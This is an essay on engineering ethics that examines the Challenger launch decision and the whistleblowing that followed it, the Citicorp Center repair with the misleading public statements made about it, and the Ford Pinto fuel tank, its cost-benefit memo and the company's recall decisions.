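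Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him, and Mulloy said that he always probed a contractor's reasoning. Neither man could easily have said otherwise, so their statements are weak evidence. Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol is a better reason to doubt that pressure explains everything. It gave Thiokol's executives a veto, which they could have used by repeating what Lund had already said. Pressure helps explain why they wanted to change their minds, but they also needed an argument that made the change seem reasonable.

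One explanation is that the burden of proof was reversed. Normally a contractor had to show NASA that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that on the evening before the launch, Thiokol was instead trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. He said he did not notice the reversal until days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that every joint would fail would have been wrong, since five of Challenger's six field joints held.

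The evidence was inconclusive, so whichever side had to prove its case was bound to lose. In his Commission testimony, McDonald fairly described the evidence as not totally conclusive but "going in the wrong direction". Under the usual rule, such doubt would have delayed the launch. NASA also had no common scale for weighing it. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes NASA's overall shuttle risk assessments as entirely qualitative, so nobody could compare "a much higher risk" with the cost of a day's delay.

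The same reversal happened the next morning in a separate dispute. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might strike it. One of its vice presidents said afterwards that he could not prove the launch was safe, as NASA normally asked him to do. The Commission thought NASA seemed to be asking Rockwell to prove that it was unsafe instead. Different officials handled the ice, so Mulloy's temperament can't explain this reversal.

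### Normalisation of deviance

The years before the reversal help explain it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who published her study of the launch decision in 1996, coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for how people gradually come to accept anomalies as normal because earlier ones have caused no disaster. She offered it as an alternative to the view that managers knowingly risked lives.

The O-rings fit her description closely. The design called for no hot gas to touch the rings. When gas burned them, engineers calculated how much burning a ring could survive, and NASA treated anything below that limit as acceptable. Aldrich found that Marshall had not classed the erosion as an anomaly, so it was missing from the anomaly reports sent to his office, although some readiness reviews mentioned it briefly. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette because each safe flight made the next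 one seem less risky.

By January 1986, flying with imperfect seals was the established practice, and the engineers were asking for a change. This is probably why Mulloy thought they had to give him proof. Boisjoly himself told the Commission that the ring's performance early in ignition had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions.

Vaughan's idea explains the teleconference less well. The engineers did not regard a launch at 31°F as normal, and neither did Lund when he wrote his charts. Nobody had experience of launching in such cold, so nobody could have grown used to it. The idea also doesn't explain Reinartz's silence, or what Marshall's officials told the Commission afterwards. At the first public hearing, Lovingood said that Thiokol had recommended proceeding, but left out the engineers' objections.

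Normalisation best explains why NASA was still flying with this joint in 1986. The reversed burden of proof explains why the engineers lost the argument even though nobody had refuted them. Pressure from an important customer is the most likely reason Thiokol's executives accepted the reversal instead of using their veto. None of this excuses Lund, who was still an engineer when he acted as a manager.

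### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

McDonald interrupted the Commission's closed hearing on 10 February, and four days later he and Boisjoly gave formal testimony, also in private. The philosopher Michael Davis later drew on Boisjoly's testimony for a theory of when people must speak out. On 19 February Boisjoly met a reporter from National Public Radio (NPR) in a hotel room in Alabama, while Ebeling spoke to another at home in Utah. Thiokol had ordered its engineers not to discuss the accident publicly, and both men feared for their jobs, so NPR broadcast their accounts the next day without their names. These interviews were plainly whistleblowing, whether or not Boisjoly's testimony was.

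After Thiokol moved McDonald and Boisjoly into lesser roles, members of Congress vowed that the company would never get another NASA contract if it punished engineers for speaking out. The threat led Thiokol to put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint, work he later called "the best therapy in the world".

Boisjoly's career at Thiokol did not recover, and he left the company and became a prominent speaker on engineering ethics. In *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* he argued that neither organisation had adequately changed its approach to risk after the accident. He died in 2012. Ebeling, who had not confronted anyone in public, told NPR thirty years after the launch that God should have picked someone else for the job. Hundreds of listeners wrote to comfort him, and two people who had rejected the engineers' advice in 1986 told him he had done his part.

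McDonald's recovery depended on unusual leverage. Thiokol needed NASA's business, Congress controlled NASA's money, and seven people had died on live television. An engineer whose warning had stopped the launch would have had none of that support, because no accident would have shown that the warning was right.

### Could a call to the press have stopped it?

Thiokol reversed its advice at about 11 p.m., and Challenger launched at 11:38 the next morning, so the engineers had a little over twelve hours to go to the press. Public interest was higher than usual because a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, was on board. But a reporter would have had to find the engineers credible, understand the problem and check it with NASA overnight. NASA would probably have replied that Thiokol recommended launching, and it had the recommendation with Kilminster's signature as proof.

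At about 5 a.m., Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F. Lucas was reassured by Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch and did not pursue the matter. He testified that he would have objected had he known that Thiokol's engineers almost unanimously opposed the launch.

Warning top management directly could also fail. At 9 a.m. Rockwell's representatives told Aldrich that they could not assure him the ice was safe. He took this as a reservation rather than an objection and went ahead. The Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous.

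A newspaper story was unlikely to stop the launch unless a reporter's question happened to reach Aldrich or Gene Thomas, the launch director. A call from an engineer to either man had a better chance, provided the caller said plainly that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. NASA had told everyone involved to take objections about the weather to Aldrich or his superior, Jesse Moore. Thomas later said he would have waited, but this deserves some caution because he said it after seven people had died. Still, he would have had to weigh an explicit objection from the people who knew the seal best.

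The easiest chance to object came earlier, when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Hardy, who was on the line, had just said he would not launch over Thiokol's objections. An engineer who spoke up then would have contradicted his own executives in front of their customer, and Hardy might have decided that only the executives spoke for Thiokol. Boisjoly said in 1987 that he could have done nothing more, because he had been talking to people with the power to stop the launch. They did have that power, but so did Aldrich, Moore and Thomas, and none of those three knew he objected.

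## Does the Citicorp Center repair show a warning heeded?

Thiokol's engineers had to persuade other people to act on their warning. William LeMessurier, who had designed the steel frame of the Citicorp Center in New York, ran his own firm, so no superior could overrule him when he decided in July 1978 that a storm could bring the tower down. Welders were strengthening it within two weeks. It is now doubtful that a student's warning ever reached him, though the usual account is that an engineering student spotted the flaw and LeMessurier had the humility to listen. Engineers also dispute whether the winds he feared were the dangerous ones.

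### A tower on four columns

Citicorp wanted a whole block of midtown Manhattan. St Peter's Church owned one corner and agreed to sell if Citicorp built it a new church on the same spot, with none of the tower's columns passing through it. LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, therefore raised the 59-storey tower on a central core and four 114-foot columns, one under the middle of each side, which left the corners overhanging by 72 feet.

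*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the New Yorker article that made the case public, describes the frame above the columns. Behind the aluminium skin, 48 diagonal braces in six tiers of eight formed large V shapes, or chevrons. They made the tower unusually light, with 25,000 tons of steel compared with the Empire State Building's 60,000.

Light towers sway, so LeMessurier added a tuned mass damper near the top, a 410-ton block of concrete that floated on a film of oil and was attached to springs. When the tower moved, the block's inertia countered the movement. The damper was meant to keep the occupants comfortable, and it ran on electricity.

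LeMessurier's design called for welded joints in the braces. According to Kremer's *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* (2002), Bethlehem Steel, which put up the frame, offered Citicorp a $250,000 credit to use bolts instead. LeMessurier's New York office accepted in August 1974. Bolts are weaker than full welds but cheaper, and they were a normal choice. LeMessurier said he heard about the change only in May 1978, when a steel company objected to the cost of similar welds on a project in Pittsburgh.

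### How 40% more wind became 160% more load

A quartering wind blows at a corner of a building and pushes on two sides at once. Sean Brady, a forensic engineer, explains that a building that can resist head-on winds can typically resist quartering winds too. New York's building code required a calculation only for head-on winds. In June 1978 LeMessurier calculated the effect of quartering winds, partly as material for a class he taught at Harvard, and found that they raised the tension in four of the eight braces in each tier by 40%.

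Geometry gives the same figure. A force at 45 degrees splits into two components, each about 71% of the original force. If both components pull on the same brace, they add up to about 141% of it.

The braces could take the extra tension, but the bolts could not. Wind pulls on the joints while the building's weight presses them together, and the bolts carry only the difference. The weight stays the same however hard the wind blows. If a head-on wind produces 100 units of tension and the building's weight offsets 75, the bolts carry 25.

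| Wind | Tension from wind | Offset by weight | Left for the bolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Quartering, 40% more tension | 140 | 75 | 65 |

The load on the bolts rises from 25 to 65 units, an increase of 160%. The size of the increase depends on how much of the tension the weight cancels. If the weight canceled only 50 units, the load would rise from 50 to 90, an increase of 80%.

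The standard for joints in structural columns allowed for this effect by requiring an extra margin of strength. On 24 July LeMessurier learned that his New York team had considered only head-on winds. The team had also classed the braces as trusses, which were exempt from the margin. *LeMessurier Stands Tall*, Vardaro's study for architects, gives figures for one joint. The team subtracted the full 1.6 million pounds of weight from 2 million pounds of wind tension, leaving 400,000 pounds, which required four bolts. The column standard let engineers subtract only three-quarters of the weight. That would have left 800,000 pounds, so by that standard the joint needed eight bolts even in a head-on wind.

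### One chance in sixteen

LeMessurier took his numbers to Alan Davenport, whose laboratory in Canada had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel. Davenport's team told him that the increase could exceed 40% in a real storm, because gusts would set the tower vibrating. LeMessurier then checked the frame joint by joint and found that the weakest joint was at the thirtieth floor. If it failed, the whole tower would fall. Weather records suggested that a storm strong enough to break it occurred about once every sixteen years.

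A one-in-sixteen chance each year adds up to nearly 50% over ten years. With the damper running, LeMessurier put the yearly chance at one in 55, or about 17% over ten years. Michael Greenburg's history of the affair, *The Great Miscalculation* (2025), gives the yearly chance as one in 50, according to *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025), a review from the American Society of Civil Engineers. But a storm that threatened the tower could also cut the damper's power.

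LeMessurier later said he had considered both suicide and saying nothing. Only Davenport knew the full implications, and LeMessurier was sure he would keep quiet. Vardaro doubts that LeMessurier took either option seriously. Kremer argues more harshly that someone who expects colleagues to hide such a danger misunderstands professional ethics.

### The repair

The insurers' representatives told LeMessurier not to discuss the matter with anyone else, and their lawyers questioned him on 1 August. They brought in Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center. He said that if LeMessurier was right, the problem was very serious. Robertson refused to count the damper as a safety device, because nobody had proved that it worked as one.

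The next day LeMessurier and Stubbins met John Reed, a Citicorp executive with an engineering background. LeMessurier proposed that welders, working inside plywood enclosures, attach two-inch-thick steel plates over more than 200 joints, at a cost he guessed at $1 million. Walter Wriston, the bank's chairman, offered his support that day. Nobody demanded proof that the tower would fall, whereas NASA's managers in effect demanded proof of failure from Thiokol.

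Citicorp bought emergency generators for the damper, and Robertson hired forecasters to predict the wind four times a day. Carpenters opened the walls from 5 p.m., and welders worked from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., seven nights a week, with the fire alarms off. LeMessurier kept recalculating which joint to fix next.

On 1 September Hurricane Ella was off Cape Hatteras and heading for New York. By then the welders had fixed the worst joints, and LeMessurier calculated that the tower could survive a two-hundred-year storm if the damper kept running. Ella turned out to sea. The welders finished in October, and LeMessurier calculated that the tower could now withstand a seven-hundred-year storm without the damper.

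Estimates of the repair's cost range from $4.3 million to $8 million. Citicorp accepted the $2 million that LeMessurier's insurer had agreed to pay. According to the Online Ethics Center, the insurer later lowered his premium.

### What the public heard

In its press release of 8 August, Citicorp said the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger." A Citicorp vice president told the *Daily News* that the tower could already withstand a hundred-year wind, although LeMessurier's own figure was sixteen years. The acting building commissioner, Blaise Parascandola, heard the truth from LeMessurier that afternoon, then told reporters that the work was a precaution. The *Daily News* quoted him as saying that improbable winds of up to 150 miles per hour could break bolts, but according to Vardaro, LeMessurier estimated the failure speed at 70 miles per hour.

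LeMessurier had supplied the cover story himself. Davenport's laboratory had mentioned that likely wind speeds were slightly higher than it had estimated in 1973, and LeMessurier gave this to Citicorp as an explanation for the press and tenants.

On 9 August a *New York Times* reporter tried to reach LeMessurier. When he called back that evening, he found that a strike had just closed the city's main newspapers, which stayed shut until several weeks after the welding ended. The strike was lucky for Citicorp, but it only partly explains why the story stayed hidden. The trade magazine *Engineering News-Record* (ENR) was still publishing, and LeMessurier himself falsely told it that the tower had well over the support it needed.

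He defended the deception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1995, saying that "white lies at this point are entirely moral" because the alternative was to terrify people unnecessarily. His defence has some merit, since panic can hurt people too, and Citicorp and the city did have a plan to evacuate the tower and the surrounding neighbourhood if forecasters expected high winds. But Robertson worried less about hurricanes, which give hours or days of warning, than about a sudden tornado, against which an evacuation plan is little use. The Red Cross estimated that a collapse could kill up to 200,000 people, and the deception kept them from deciding for themselves whether to stay away.

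Kremer calls this paternalism. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics board considered a very similar hypothetical case in 1998. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate concern, but concluded that leaving thousands of people uninformed over a significant period was "not a valid alternative". Vardaro suggests that LeMessurier's duty to his client might have overridden any obligation to say more. That duty could excuse silence, but it hardly justifies telling a magazine something false, especially since LeMessurier's professional code put public safety first.

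Citicorp could also have avoided both lying and causing a panic by announcing that some joints were weaker than intended, that welders were fixing them, and that it would clear the building if forecasters expected high winds. Some tenants would probably have left for a few weeks. That would have embarrassed and inconvenienced the bank, but it is hard to see how it would have endangered anyone.

Avoiding panic no longer justified secrecy after October 1978, when the tower was safe, yet the crisis stayed secret until Morgenstern's article in May 1995. A month before the article appeared, LeMessurier gave a conference of engineers a talk about wind that covered Citicorp at length but left out the crisis. He also told an MIT audience that he knew of a fifty-storey building that was "totally under-designed" and likely to collapse, but would not name it. Vardaro suggests he meant to show that his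 own disclosure had been a choice. If the claim was true, though, he was keeping quiet about a danger to another building's occupants, which he had refused to do in 1978.

### Credit and blame

After LeMessurier died in 2007, Tara Hoke, the American Society of Civil Engineers' general counsel, called his conduct "praiseworthy and exemplary" and argued that he had fulfilled his duty to remove a danger to the public. Her column does not mention the press statements. Arthur Nusbaum, who managed the construction work, made a more practical argument to Morgenstern. He said that if people ruin an engineer for admitting a mistake, nobody else will admit one. That is a good reason to treat such an engineer generously, whatever one thinks of the cover story.

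It is less clear how much LeMessurier admitted. He said he had not examined quartering winds during the design and did not know about the bolts. Robert McNamara, who managed the project in LeMessurier's Cambridge office, told Kremer that LeMessurier had studied quartering winds early on and decided they were not the worst case. McNamara also said the two of them had discussed the change to bolts. Stanley Goldstein, who ran the New York office, said engineers always considered quartering winds, but this tower seemed obviously able to resist them. Both men had reputations to protect. Still, Kremer found that New York's code had required designers to consider wind from any direction until late 1968, so the idea was not unusual.

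Greenburg's book draws on LeMessurier's private file on the crisis and on Morgenstern's interview notes. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It* says the book reveals less flattering motives and takes away some, though not all, of the credit LeMessurier earned by confessing. ENR was one of the publications he misled, which gave it a reason of its own to be unimpressed.

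ENR puts much of the blame on how the work was divided. LeMessurier's Cambridge practice conceived the frame, a joint venture in New York handled the details, and the steel company proposed the bolts. LeMessurier said he never knew who had done the calculations for the change. ENR compares this with the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where a steel connection changed during construction without a thorough review by a structural engineer. Walkways there collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people. Vardaro thinks an open account of the Citicorp mistake probably would not have prevented the collapse, because the Hyatt's engineers had dismissed complaints from their own contractors.

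### Two students

LeMessurier told Morgenstern that a young man studying engineering in New Jersey had phoned him in June 1978. The student's professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. LeMessurier was in a meeting and promised to call back. He later explained that the columns' position helped the tower resist quartering winds.

Many accounts identify the caller as Diane Hartley, who wrote her undergraduate thesis at Princeton on the tower. The Online Ethics Center reports that she dealt with Joel Weinstein, a junior engineer in the New York office, who sent her plans and calculations. Her own calculations showed that quartering winds produced much higher stresses than head-on winds. She asked for the firm's figures on this, which Weinstein promised to send, but they never arrived. He assured her that the building was safe and that its design was "more efficient". She deferred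 to him and quoted him in the thesis, although her numbers contradicted him, as her adviser pointed out. According to the 99% Invisible podcast episode *Structural Integrity*, she learned of the crisis only when she saw a BBC documentary.

Lee DeCarolis says in *Citicorp Building* that he was the caller. In the spring of 1978 he was a first-year architecture student in Newark, New Jersey, writing a paper for a professor who had doubts about the columns. He phoned LeMessurier, who had a meeting and called back half an hour later. DeCarolis says he knew nothing about quartering winds or bolts and never suggested that anything was wrong with the building.

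His account fits LeMessurier's well, although he had read a retelling of the story before he came forward, which may have shaped his memory. The Online Ethics Center reports, by way of Hartley, that LeMessurier later said he had not spoken with the student, which doesn't fit either version. Marani (2025), in *'The Great Miscalculation' Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis*, writes that both students asked about diagonal winds, but DeCarolis says he did not. Most likely, DeCarolis made the call, Hartley raised the danger, and later accounts merged the two. Vardaro says Hartley's inquiry reached LeMessurier, but admits that he never made clear how much of it the junior engineer passed on.

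If so, LeMessurier heeded his own calculation, which a harmless question had prompted. His firm met the actual warning with reassurance.

### Was the tower in danger?

Wind engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested the idea that quartering winds, which strike a building's corners, were the main threat. In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section and Mid-Side Base Columns*, Park, Duthinh and colleagues (2019) simulated a similar frame on a computer, using pressure data from a wind-tunnel model in Tokyo. The peak load on the braces, as a share of what they could bear, was 20% to 30% lower in quartering winds than in head-on winds. In one of the lower braces, it was 0.53 instead of 0.72.

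The Tokyo model stood alone in open terrain, while Citicorp's tower stands among other tall buildings. Dat Duthinh, one of the team, later obtained results from the original tests in Canada, which had included the buildings within 2,000 feet. In those tests too, head-on winds did more to tip the tower over than corner winds. In *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* (2020), Duthinh concludes that LeMessurier probably treated a corner wind as two full head-on winds pushing steadily on adjacent sides at once. That would double the load on some braces, and LeMessurier showed a sketch of such a doubling in his 1995 lecture. But wind fluctuates, and the loads on two sides do not peak together.

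The claim of an error calls for some care, because Davenport, a leading authority on fluctuating wind loads, had seen LeMessurier's calculations. Duthinh himself finds it surprising that the error went uncorrected at that meeting. He also cites a current American design standard, which counts each of two simultaneous wind loads at 75% of its full value. Under that rule, a brace that took both loads would still carry one and a half times the load from one side. The case against LeMessurier's calculation therefore rests on the wind-tunnel measurements, not on the rule.

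The studies also do not account for the missing bolts. NIST's *Blown Away*, a post by Duthinh, says the repair would have been unnecessary if the tower had been safe in head-on winds. But the joints had half the bolts that the standard for columns required for those winds. If a head-on wind had produced 10% more tension than the design allowed for, the load on the bolts would have risen from 400,000 to 600,000 pounds, by Vardaro's figures. Park and colleagues could not check this because they lacked complete blueprints and chose their own sizes for the steel. So LeMessurier was probably wrong about which wind was dangerous, but the joints may have needed strengthening anyway.

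### Was he right to act?

The repair was clearly right given what LeMessurier believed. Even if he had given his calculation only a one-in-ten chance of being correct, the yearly risk of collapse would still have been about 1 in 160. If a collapse killed 1,000 people, far fewer than the Red Cross feared, that risk would mean about six expected deaths a year. Even at $8 million, the repair cost less than 5% of what Citicorp had paid for the tower. LeMessurier also did what he could to check his numbers by taking them to Davenport before he told anyone else. Waiting for a better method of calculation would have taken decades.

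The same beliefs make the false statements harder to defend, because the more likely he thought a collapse was, the more the people nearby needed to know. Secrecy also kept his reasoning from other engineers, who might have found the mistake about the wind much sooner. The chance of their finding it was a good reason to publish once the tower was safe, though not to delay the welding.

The response was quick in large part because of LeMessurier's position. He had authority over the design, an affordable repair to propose, and a client with the money to pay for it and an executive who understood engineering. Hartley had reached a similar result from the firm's own drawings, but she could only ask a junior engineer, Weinstein, about it. The later wind studies suggest that Weinstein may have been right that quartering winds were not a problem, but he never sent her the calculations that would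 have let her check.

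## What was the Ford Pinto memo, and who inside Ford objected?

LeMessurier persuaded his client to remove the danger he had calculated, but in the popular story of the Ford Pinto, Ford decided that removing a known danger would cost too much. Mark Dowie told that story in Mother Jones in 1977. He wrote that Ford's engineers found before production that rear-end collisions would easily rupture the car's fuel tank. In his account, Ford left the tank alone for years because a cost-benefit analysis put the cost of an $11 improvement above the value of the lives it would save.

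Ford's engineers found the weakness, and Ford knew of cheap remedies. But the famous analysis was not about the Pinto, and Ford's staff wrote it in 1973, about three years after the car went on sale.

### What the memo was for

Two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, wrote the seven-page memo. J. C. Echold, Ford's director of automotive safety, attached it to a letter to the Department of Transportation, whose National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles. Ford was opposing a proposed rule on how much fuel a vehicle could leak, mainly when testers turned it over. The memo's sum, as Mother Jones printed it, works out like this:

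| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of altering cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The memo covered 12.5 million vehicles, too many for the Pinto to be its subject. Dowie himself wrote that Ford made about half a million Pintos a year and that a little over two million were on the road. All manufacturers together sold roughly 12.5 million cars and light trucks a year in the United States.

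The $200,000 represented what a road death cost society, not what Ford expected to pay a victim's family. NHTSA had estimated that cost at $200,725 in 1972, and Ford rounded it down. Dowie says the car industry had pressed the agency to produce the estimate. Either way, Grush and Saunby were comparing the cost of a rule with its benefit to the whole country, as regulators often do, not the cost of repairs with the cost of lawsuits.

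There were still good reasons to distrust Ford's calculation. Andrew McGuire, of a burn centre in California, told Dowie that car fires injure about ten people for each one they kill, whereas Ford had assumed one injury per death. With 1,800 injuries instead of 180, the benefit rises to about $158 million, more than the cost. But Ford counted only serious burns, and McGuire's ratio may include milder ones, which would be assigned a lower value. Dowie also objected that a rubber bladder inside the tank would cost only $5.08 per vehicle. At that price the total cost would be $63.5 million, still above Ford's figure for the benefit.

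Later evidence did not settle whether such rules were worth their cost. NHTSA eventually applied a fuel-leakage rule, Standard 301, to cars starting with the 1977 model year. In 1983 it estimated that the rule prevented about 400 deaths a year, but in 1990 it found no effect on deaths.

### What Ford knew about the Pinto's tank

The better evidence against Ford comes from a lawsuit. In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when a larger Ford hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The California Court of Appeal described how Ford had designed and tested the car in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). Ford was appealing against a jury's verdict, so the court resolved every conflict in the evidence in favour of the plaintiffs,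 and its account is therefore the strongest version of the case against Ford.

Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the Pinto, wanted it to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Ford was in a hurry and let the styling determine much of the engineering. The fuel tank went behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a collision. Exposed bolts on the axle housing could puncture the tank if a collision pushed it forward.

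Ford crash-tested prototypes and finished Pintos against a proposed federal standard that allowed a car to leak only a little fuel after hitting a fixed barrier at 20 miles per hour. The cars failed. When Ford ran a finished Pinto into a barrier at 21 miles per hour, the filler neck tore off and a bolt punctured the tank. Hitting a fixed barrier is harsher than being hit by another car at the same speed, but prototypes also leaked when a moving barrier struck them at 21 miles per hour. Ford was not breaking the law, because the standard was only a proposal.

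Some modified prototypes passed, and the modifications were cheap. The court listed individual changes costing $1.80 to about $10 a car. A stronger rear structure, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and eight more inches of crush space would together have cost $15.30, less than 1% of the car's target price. On the evidence the court accepted, those changes would have protected the tank from a car like the one that hit Gray's at speeds up to 34 to 38 miles per hour. Witnesses disagreed about whether another proposed remedy, a bladder, was practical in the early 1970s.

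The document closest to the memo in the popular story is a report that Ford's engineers presented to executives in April 1971. They recommended delaying the installation of bladders or protective "flak suits" on the fuel tanks of all Ford cars, including the Pinto, from 1974 to 1976. The parts would have cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. The jury saw this report but not the Grush–Saunby memo, which the trial judge had excluded. The Pinto had already been on sale for months by April 1971, so even this report cannot explain the original design.

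In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), law professor Gary Schwartz reviewed the trial record and concluded that American custom and the need for trunk space best explained why the tank was behind the axle. One of Dowie's sources had also cited trunk space, complaining that a tank above the axle would leave room for only one set of golf clubs.

The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann argued in 1999 that the Pinto's design came out of ordinary routines in departments that each dealt with part of the problem, rather than from a single cold decision to trade lives for money. Their account is plausible for the original design, but less so for the April 1971 meeting, where executives could see both the cost of protecting the tank and the savings from delay.

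### The verdict, the recall and the acquittal

In early 1978 the Grimshaw jury awarded the boy about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award.

NHTSA began investigating the Pinto in August 1977, around the time Dowie's article appeared. In June 1978 Ford agreed to recall about 1.4 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats, according to Danley's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005). Mechanics were to fit a longer filler pipe, a new seal on the fuel cap and a plastic shield between the tank and the bolts. Dowie had written that a one-dollar plastic baffle in the same place had worked in a crash test before production began.

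That August, a van hit a 1973 Pinto in Indiana, and three teenage girls died in the fire. A grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide, but a trial jury acquitted the company in March 1980. PDHengineer, a provider of engineering courses, explains that the jury was deciding whether Ford had been reckless in carrying out the recall. The acquittal therefore did not clear the car's design, which Ford's lawyer had also defended.

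### How many people died?

Dowie wrote that, by conservative estimates, Pinto fires had killed 500 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury, and perhaps as many as 900. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto crashes with fire between 1970 and mid-1977, a figure the trade magazine WardsAuto cited when it corrected its own column about exploding Pintos. Dowie's lower estimate is more than 18 times that count. NHTSA did not establish how many of the 27 would have survived the collision without the fire, so the tank may have caused fewer deaths than that.

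Schwartz also questioned whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. Danley reports his finding that in the mid-1970s, seven of every million Pintos were in fatal crashes with fire each year, compared with 7.3 per million for small cars generally and 6.8 for all cars. But those figures cover every kind of crash, and the complaint was about rear-end collisions. For rear-end fires, a separate Ford analysis of 1975 to 1980 put the Pinto's death rate about 22% above that of other small cars. Danley notes that this comparison makes the Pinto look worse by including the Volkswagen Beetle, which did not have its tank at the back, among the other cars, but also makes it look better by including later Pintos that Ford had already improved.

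Crash test results were also mixed. In 1973 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran cars into the backs of parked small cars at just under 40 miles per hour. Both the Pinto and its rival, the Chevrolet Vega, leaked fuel, but the Datsun that hit the Pinto was much smaller than the large Plymouth that hit the Vega. The evidence suggests that the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars overall but had a specific weakness that Ford could have fixed cheaply.

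### Harley Copp and the engineers who complained

Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash-testing programme, was the most prominent insider to speak against the car. He testified for Grimshaw that top managers knew the Pinto's tank could rupture at low speeds and that remedies would cost little, but approved the car anyway to save money. His successor admitted that the test results had gone up the chain of command, which supports Copp on what the managers knew. Their motive is harder to establish, though the April 1971 report suggests that cost mattered to them.

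It is less clear what Copp said about the Pinto while he worked at Ford. He testified that he had campaigned for safety throughout his career and had raised it with Henry Ford II, the head of the company. He had also told a Senate committee that a rival's car, the Chevrolet Corvair, was unsafe, and had warned Ford executives about doctored emissions records. But the complaints about the Pinto that he described came from other people. In late 1968 or early 1969, an engineer evaluating the car's cost and weight told Copp that the fuel system worried him. The chief chassis engineer later said the same. Both complained that managers would not change the design if doing so cost money.

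Copp left Ford in 1976. He said the company had forced him to retire early because he spoke out on safety, while Ford blamed unexplained absences and poor work. The California Court of Appeal accepted Copp's version, but a rule required it to read the evidence in his side's favour, so its acceptance is only weak evidence that Ford retaliated.

Grimshaw's lawyers first met Copp in January 1977. They kept his name from Ford until he testified, and the court accepted that naming him earlier might have exposed him to harassment. He also told Schwartz that he had been a major source for Dowie's article. Epstein, a law professor who wrote about the Indiana prosecution, lists him among the witnesses in that case. This was whistleblowing, but it came more than six years after the Pinto went on sale, when Copp no longer worked at Ford and could not be fired for it.

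Other engineers kept their concerns inside the company. H. P. Snider wrote in a report marked confidential that a finished Pinto had failed at 21 miles per hour, according to the textbook chapter *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*. An anonymous engineer told Dowie about a colleague, Lou Tubben, who got permission in 1971 to give a presentation on safer fuel tanks. Tubben's boss invited all the company's engineers and its main production planners, but only Tubben and the boss came.

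An engineer named Tubben, presumably the same man, later testified as an expert for Ford at the Grimshaw trial that the Pinto met all federal regulations. That could have been true even if he thought the tank was unsafe, because the rear-end standard was not yet in force.

Dowie asked an engineer who had worked on the Pinto whether anyone had told Iacocca about the tank. "Hell no," he replied, adding that anyone who did would have been fired. His account is hard to reconcile with Copp's testimony that top managers knew, and he was speaking anonymously to a hostile reporter. But if people at Ford believed they would be fired for speaking up, nobody had to order them to keep quiet. The philosopher Richard De George later argued that they had no duty to go public. They also lacked the legal protection that car workers who report defects have today.

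### Why the recall coordinator voted no

Dennis Gioia joined Ford in 1972 with degrees in engineering and business. He had protested against the Vietnam War, and he told friends that he could do more to change business from the inside. A year later he became Ford's recall coordinator. He was 26, according to Texas Public Radio (2020). He oversaw about 100 recalls and watched incoming reports for signs that Ford needed another. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992, reprinted 2013), Gioia tries to explain why he did not recall the Pinto.

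Gioia started a file on Pintos that were "lighting up" after rear-end collisions. One report included photographs of a car in which several people had died. The photographs disturbed him, but he did not treat the case as special. To recommend a recall, he looked for either many reports or a directly traceable cause, and at first he had neither. He usually wanted 25 to 50 reports, he later told Corporate Crime Reporter in *Penn State's Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company*, and the Pinto file never had more than five.

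A rare but deadly fault takes a long time to reach a threshold like that. If NHTSA's count is right, about four people a year died in rear-end Pinto fires. At one report per death, Gioia's file would have taken about six years to reach 25 reports.

Gioia then saw a burned-out Pinto at a depot where Ford inspected failed parts, and it revolted him. He asked his department to consider a recall. His colleagues asked what evidence he had, and everyone, including Gioia himself, voted against a recall.

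In 1974 Gioia found a memo on his desk about crash tests Ford's engineers had run before production. He thinks a whistleblower left it there and sent another copy to the executives. If so, someone at Ford had bypassed the chain of command and given the recall office the traceable cause it lacked. But Ford then tested competing cars and found that their fuel tanks also ruptured, at slightly higher speeds. Gioia again voted against a recall because, as he put it in 1992, the Pinto was "merely the worst of a bad lot".

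In a 2016 interview, he said instead that the recall office had voted for a recall the second time and that the executives had refused. His earlier version is more credible because he wrote it himself, closer to the events, and it makes him look worse. Texas Public Radio also reports that he voted no both times.

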